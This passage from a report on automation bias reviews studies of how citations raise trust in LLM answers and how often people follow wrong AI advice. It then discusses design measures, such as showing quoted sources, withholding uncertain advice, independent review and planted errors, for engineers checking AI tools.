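People may trust an answer more because it has citations, whether or not they open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 303 online participants in March 2024, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search for the answer, while others saw links chosen at random from other people's questions.

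Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked a citation, by hovering over it to see the web address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Random links did not raise trust once participants had checked them. Answers with a checked random link had an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

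Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted. If people do check the answers they doubt, engineers are least likely to check a confident answer with a neat reference. However, the participants had little at stake, and the trial measured their trust but not whether the answers were right.

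### How often people follow wrong advice

Some experiments measure how often people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice also matters in engineering, because ignoring a correct warning may leave a fault in place.

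Experts also make these mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and led the expert to abandon a correct judgement in 38. This happened in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' errors were larger when they had to hurry. (The researchers give these as descriptive figures, because the sample did not suit their usual statistical tests.)

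The 7% is low partly because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. To calculate residual risk, a company needs to know what share of the wrong answers people miss. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of the 560 assessments, for example, the 38 abandoned judgements would be 27% of those 140. The West Point percentages also seem to be shares of all trials, so they probably understate how often people who received wrong advice followed it.

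People are also less likely to correct an error when doing so takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An engineering tool can easily discourage corrections in the same way if accepting a command takes one click and rejecting it means searching a manual for the right one.

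There seem to be no comparable experiments on network engineers or plant operators. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) comes closer, because it observed developers and surveyed 22 more about biased decisions and ways to prevent them. Survey respondents cannot report errors they never noticed, however. ShowNet's equipment specialists rated their chatbot more harshly than other engineers did, but nobody measured whether the specialists caught more of its mistakes.

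### Making checks more likely

Showing the quoted passage beside the claim should help, because readers no longer have to open a document and find the right page. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports interviews about chatbot designs that included a pop-up with an excerpt from the cited page. Interviews can show what people find useful, but not whether they would catch an error. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compares four ways of showing sources to people writing essays with a chatbot. Participants who had to expand a source to see its content read more often, but essays averaged about 5.4 or 5.5 citations with every design. An engineering tool should probably show the passage and its date without requiring a click, which might have let Amazon's engineer see that the page was old.

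*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested marking uncertainty more directly, though with clinicians. The AI withheld its advice when it was unsure, which reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that the patient has. The equivalent in a network would be a missed fault. If a tool gives no verdict on a firewall, an engineer might assume the firewall is fine, so the tool should state that it has not reached one. A warning on every answer, like the footer on Meta's forum, is much less useful because it does not help anyone tell doubtful answers from sound ones.

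Engineers Europe recommends independent review for high-risk uses of AI, and a company could require a second reviewer for any change it cannot undo. None of the experiments described here tested this. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but reviewers who rely on the same outdated wiki page will approve the same mistake. At Optus, three reviewers missed the same omission. The second reviewer should therefore start from different evidence, such as the device itself, and write down an answer before seeing the model's. This is still only a partial defence, because the pathologists made their own estimates first and gave up some correct ones anyway.

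A company can also plant known errors to measure how vigilant its engineers are. Airports do this with security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. PEGNL asks engineers to test AI tools on problems with known answers, and planted errors test the people who check the tools in the same way. If a company hides 20 wrong commands among a month's suggestions and its engineers catch 16, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. If they caught eight real errors in the same month, the model probably made about ten, of which they missed about two.

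The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. An invented command is easy to spot, but `maximum-paths 2` on a Cisco 8000 looks right to anyone who learned the older software. The company also needs a program that blocks every planted command before it reaches a device, and it should tell engineers that it runs such tests. There seem to be no published trials of this method with language models and engineers.

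A company could also use planted errors to test whether the other measures work. It could give half its engineers a tool that displays the quoted passage and the other half a tool that only links to it, then compare how many planted errors each group catches. It would need about 200 planted errors in each group to reliably distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 90% one. Few companies could plant that many in a month without annoying their engineers, but several operators could pool their results.
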